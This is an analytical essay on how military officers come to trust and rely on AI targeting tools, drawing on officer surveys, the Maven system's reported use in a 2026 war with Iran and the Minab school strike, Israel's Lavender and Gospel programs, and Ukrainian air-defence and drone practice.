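For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen put the same questions to 134 students on Finland's general staff officer course between 2023 and 2025. The students typically had 10 to 15 years of service, and 69 percent of those invited took part. The researchers told them to assume that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two common reasons for hesitating.

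Many officers said they could rely directly on an AI system's picture of where forces were and what they were doing if testers had examined the system sufficiently, it had proved reliable in practice and they understood how it worked. Some thought such a picture would often be better than one made by people, though they still wanted a human to interpret it. These officers did not insist on operating the system themselves. Their conditions concern warranted trust, and other people could gather much of the evidence for it.

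Respondents also answered a question about whether the military should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. The answers shifted markedly in autumn 2025, when most respondents wanted to use AI as widely as possible. They argued that limits would only give the enemy the advantage.

That shift took at most two years, far less than a career. It appeared between different groups of students, so individual students may not have changed their minds. They also gave a reason to approve of AI, not a reason to think it reliable. In Lushenko's conjoint study, too, officers trusted a system no more when Russia or China had adopted it. Fear of falling behind can apparently speed up approval much more easily than it can create trust, although in Lushenko's other experiment, officers who felt this fear tended to trust AI more.

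The American surveys of October and November 2023 and the Australian survey of 2019 each measured opinion only once, and AI has improved greatly since. An officer who now uses capable AI agents every day might rate the same imaginary weapon differently. Some newer surveys cover other groups and other questions. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, introduces a survey on how respondents weigh the dangers of AI, including loss of control, against the strategic need to deploy it. This is closer to measuring approval than to measuring whether a commander would rely on a particular weapon.

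Nearly all this evidence comes from Western forces. Lushenko mentions research on South Korean soldiers, but says it mostly describes their attitudes without testing what changes them. Chinese or Russian officers might answer similarly about accuracy but very differently about outside regulation. American planners have little evidence for assuming that rival commanders would be equally reluctant to rely on AI.

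## How quickly commanders came to rely on AI in recent wars

Officers can approve of a system they distrust, so surveys are a weak guide to how long distrust keeps AI out of use, and wartime practice is a more direct test. When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of a targeting program called the Maven Smart System. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Such heavy use so early in the war suggests that commanders did not have to trust AI before relying on it.

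### What Maven does and what people approve

Maven, built by the software company Palantir, shows satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications on one screen. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described how US forces had used it in Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the software combined information on enemy positions into a shared picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed how to attack and with what munitions. Air Force Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

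Maven is a decision-support system and does not fire weapons itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that humans make the final decisions, while AI turns work that took hours or days "into seconds" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The officer who approves a strike is therefore judging a set of conclusions, which is harder than judging a single label. Suppose the software has to reach five conclusions, such as the location, the type of building and its current use. If each is right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, about one set in ten contains a mistake. An officer could agree with every conclusion they have time to check and still approve a bad strike.

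### Nine years of practice, or much less

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon starts Project Maven to find objects in drone video |
| 2020 | The Army's 18th Airborne Corps begins a series of targeting exercises with AI |
| February 2024 | Central Command uses Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria |
| January 2026 | Hegseth announces an "AI-first" strategy |
| 28 February 2026 | The war with Iran begins |
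| March 2026 | The Pentagon makes Maven a program of record, which gives it long-term status, and tells every service to adopt it by September |

The best-known result from before the Iran war comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, which Kahn and colleagues report used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is impressive evidence of speed and saved labour, but the 2003 cell worked in a real war, against an enemy trying to hide. The comparison also doesn't show how often the 20 people would have noticed a wrong target.

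US forces went from a few dozen AI-assisted strikes in 2024 to thousands two years later, and the Pentagon gave Maven its formal status only after the war had begun, which suggests that reliance came quickly. But nearly nine years of development and more than five years of exercises came first, so the dates also roughly fit the argument for delay.

The second reading overstates how much practice anyone had with the system used in the war. Anthropic released its first Claude model in 2023, so nobody could have had more than about three years' experience with the part that ranks targets and drafts legal reasons. Learning how often Maven confused one kind of vehicle with another taught officers little about those newer functions. Many of the exercises' early participants would also have moved to other postings before 2026.

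Some of the nine years went into engineering the software rather than building trust in it. According to Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Analysts who rechecked everything at that stage were relying on the software about as much as its accuracy justified. The figures are too old to describe the system used in Iran, and no newer ones are public, so nobody outside the government can say when Maven became good enough that its users' caution was delaying its use.

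Heavy use also doesn't show whether officers trusted Maven or had no other way to keep up with their orders. To find out, researchers would need to know how many recommendations officers rejected, how long they spent on each one, and whether the rejected ones were wrong. The Pentagon has published none of this for the Iran war. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, but that figure doesn't show how closely forces followed the software.

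### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, US missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to at least 175, including about 120 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been inside the base. Walls had separated the two for years, and the school had its own website.

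The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. The findings were still unpublished at the end of November. Most public information about AI's part in the strike comes from officials speaking anonymously.

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common human error rather than AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images.

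By summer, the source of the outdated information was clearer. In July, lawmakers wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that an analyst had reportedly noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed (letter published by Senator Schiff's office, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg, in an investigation from September, that such observations never reached the main targeting database, and they also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI (cited in Chennamkulath, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

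The earlier and later accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and the software processed it as designed. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which is the most important detail for calibration. It comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter summarising Bloomberg, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, the staff trusted Maven to do a job that nobody had built it to do. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

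A one-page list of what Maven did not check could have corrected that belief in minutes, and Maven's developers already had the information to write it. Specific warnings of this kind seem to help people more than general explanations do. More accurate image recognition would not have corrected the belief, and a longer run of successful strikes might have strengthened it.

Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Better software could thus close the gap between trust and performance without anyone learning anything, by making the staff's mistaken belief largely true.

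That depends on which data the new check uses. If it uses only the database that was wrong about Minab, it will find the record consistent and approve the target again, much as one Patriot radar could appear to confirm another's false track. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. Such a comparison could have revealed the school.

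### Whether approval amounts to control

Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. If so, having a human in the loop did not protect the school. Oliverio reported that witnesses had told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The notice for a hearing held that day, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others, but no serving officers, who could have described how the reviews worked.

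One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of Carnegie, later told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. How much time they have depends on how many operators there are. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but a hundred operators sharing the work could spend more than two hours on each target, so the pace alone doesn't prove that nobody checked them.

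Shortly before the war, Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. Working around the clock, ten people could have spent about 14 minutes on each of the first day's targets, while one person could have spent only 86 seconds. By Erfan's account, no civilian harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

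An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and must confirm the system's work without time to review it independently. Approval may then become "a ritual". The essay suggests that a commander can exercise more judgement beforehand, by setting the area, the types of target, the required confidence and the conditions for calling off an attack. This could work well if the limits cover the right danger. A rule against striking any building without a photograph from the past year would probably have protected the school, while a rule requiring high confidence might not have, because there was no reason for doubt in the record.

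*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can sometimes make things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot is told to keep both hands off the stick because the flight computer is more reliable. This is a good case for trusting a machine over an expert, but every launch is much like the last, and a failure is obvious within seconds. Targeting decisions vary more, and errors in them take longer to notice.

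Two proposals in Washington would require human review by law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants humans to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. A bipartisan bill goes further and would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

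Neither would clearly have prevented the Minab strike. Five seconds is too short to discover that a record is out of date. The bill would have helped only if commanders had chosen a source that was both independent and recent, and the most readily available non-AI source was the military's own database, where the mistake came from. The bill's five-year limit also assumes that AI targeting will deserve more trust by then, whatever happens in the meantime. If the limit depended instead on the error rate found in those checks, supervision would end sooner for more accurate software.

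### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's army had used AI on a large scale to recommend targets before the Iran war. In Gaza from October 2023, its Gospel program suggested buildings and other structures to strike, and its Lavender program searched data on the population for suspected members of armed groups.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that some of the six Israeli intelligence officers it had interviewed spent only about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had picked out, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army denied this, calling Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the report of decisions in seconds was probably wrong. They cite later reporting that attributes the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept.

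The accounts may describe different units or different weeks, and the army has not released records that would settle the matter. In the similar dispute over Gospel, the army said its goal was a complete match between the program's recommendation and a person's identification. But complete agreement could mean either that the software is excellent or that people have stopped disagreeing with it, and an outsider could not tell which from the match alone.

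According to +972, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of its selections and found roughly 90 percent of them correct. If that is accurate, an army can gather statistical evidence about an AI system very quickly. A random sample of 400 with 90 percent correct would put the true figure between about 87 and 93 percent. The staff didn't have to wait for strikes, because they could compare the selections with intelligence they already held. But "correct" then means only that the selections matched their files, which may have been wrong.

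The army would have gone ahead knowing that about one selection in ten was mistaken. Its trust could then have been well calibrated on average, so those who approved the program would not have been showing automation bias. They had decided how many wrongly chosen people to accept. A force that tolerates more mistakes can finish testing sooner without improving the software. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten takes only 29 flawless trials, about a hundredth of the number needed to rule out one in 1,000.

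### Ukrainian crews and drone makers

Urgency shortened training for Ukraine's Patriot crews even though the technology stayed the same. In January 2023 about 65 Ukrainian soldiers began learning the system at Fort Sill in Oklahoma. They finished in about ten weeks and went on to further training in Europe, whereas the full American training can take as long as a year, depending on the job. The first Patriots reached Ukraine in April. In early May a crew shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, and the Pentagon confirmed it. Later that month Ukraine said it had shot down six more in one night.

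The Ukrainian crews had not received a better or simpler Patriot, so improved software can't explain their shorter course. The commander at Fort Sill credited their knowledge of air defence and their combat experience. Many American trainees are new recruits, so the two courses are not directly comparable. The Ukrainians may have already learned much of the longer course's material years earlier, on other weapons.

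The results, like Patriot's record against Scuds in 1991, are better evidence of skill against missiles than of calibrated trust. In August 2024 one of Ukraine's first F-16s crashed during a large Russian attack, killing the pilot, and a Ukrainian member of parliament said that a Patriot had shot it down. The air force did not confirm this at the time. Even if it was true, one accident would be weak evidence that ten weeks of training had been too short, since crews with far more training have also shot down friendly aircraft.

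Ukraine's drone makers have been more cautious about giving AI control. Every company that spoke to Air Force Times said it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of them, said automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in a large offensive against targets in the open. His company is working to reduce the operator's role.

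The companies' trust in AI looks well calibrated, even though their country has strong reasons to hurry. Their caution is hard to explain if urgency alone makes people hand decisions to machines. However, the companies have an interest in sounding responsible, and their customers at the front may behave differently.

### Four causes of faster reliance

Better AI may be one reason commanders came to rely on Maven so quickly. People could not sort intelligence from thousands of sources as fast as the software does, and the software must have improved since 2017. If performance were the main reason, though, forces should have used Maven freely where it was accurate and checked it closely where it was weak. The checks failed in the strike on Minab, but nobody has published enough other cases to show a pattern.

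Urgency can make people use a system before they have settled their doubts. A Central Command official told Bloomberg in 2024 that the command had gone from testing Maven in exercises to using it in operations after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The software did not suddenly improve that month. Fear of losing time can bring forward first use by years, but crews start with only the understanding they already had.

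Orders have a similar effect. Once leaders had ordered strikes on more than 1,000 targets in a day, staff could not have prepared them all by the old methods. An officer might have refused to approve a particular target but probably could not have refused to work with Maven.

The last cause is less tolerance for delay, which in practice means accepting more risk of error. Examples include Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate and the cuts to the staff who reviewed civilian harm. Unlike urgency, this acceptance of risk can outlast the emergency because it becomes part of budgets and rules.

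All four causes operated together in the Iran war, so it is nearly impossible to say how much each contributed. Ukraine's cases separate them a little better, because its Patriot course holds the technology constant and its drone makers were cautious despite the urgency. A proper comparison would give different versions of the software to units under the same orders, or follow one unit before and after an upgrade. The services now adopting Maven could provide a similar comparison. If they learn its weaknesses in months, whereas the 18th Airborne Corps had years to do so, then mature software or lessons from earlier users must have shortened the process. But they could also meet the September deadline by installing the program without learning its weaknesses.

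### The Pentagon's policy and its critics

Pentagon officials talked mostly about speed in 2026. Hegseth's strategy memos called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in May, described how Stanley's office was equipping those whose work was "most operationally demanding". The department also rejected limits Anthropic wanted on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the dispute went to court.

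Commanders have a reasonable case for adopting AI quickly. A commander who waits for perfect evidence may lose people to an enemy who didn't wait, and slow human targeting has killed many civilians too. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software could check those assumptions more consistently than a tired analyst, but Lewis says militaries don't get such tools because they rarely ask for them.

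Some critics accept much of the case for speed. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) concedes that Western forces can't keep their present oversight if they want to target at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree which judgements must stay human before they fully integrate the systems. In British practice, for instance, a legal adviser says whether a force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser says whether it should, and an AI that drafts legal justifications helps only with the legal question.

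Feldstein objects that leaders have confused the number of strikes with success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war went on. Slow targeting was not what kept the United States from winning, so relying fully on a targeting system may yield less than the argument for delay assumes.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select and engage targets, but Maven only recommends targets. Congress has begun to address this gap. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a House plan that would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that influences decisions about the use of force, including software that develops targets or recommends engagements.

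The policy may also slow the learning its supporters expect from wartime use. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of strikes, because a force that doesn't check can't tell whether its AI is making things better or worse. Central Command's civilian casualty team did part of that checking, but only one person is left to do it. Officers can therefore approve thousands more of Maven's recommendations and seldom find out which were wrong.
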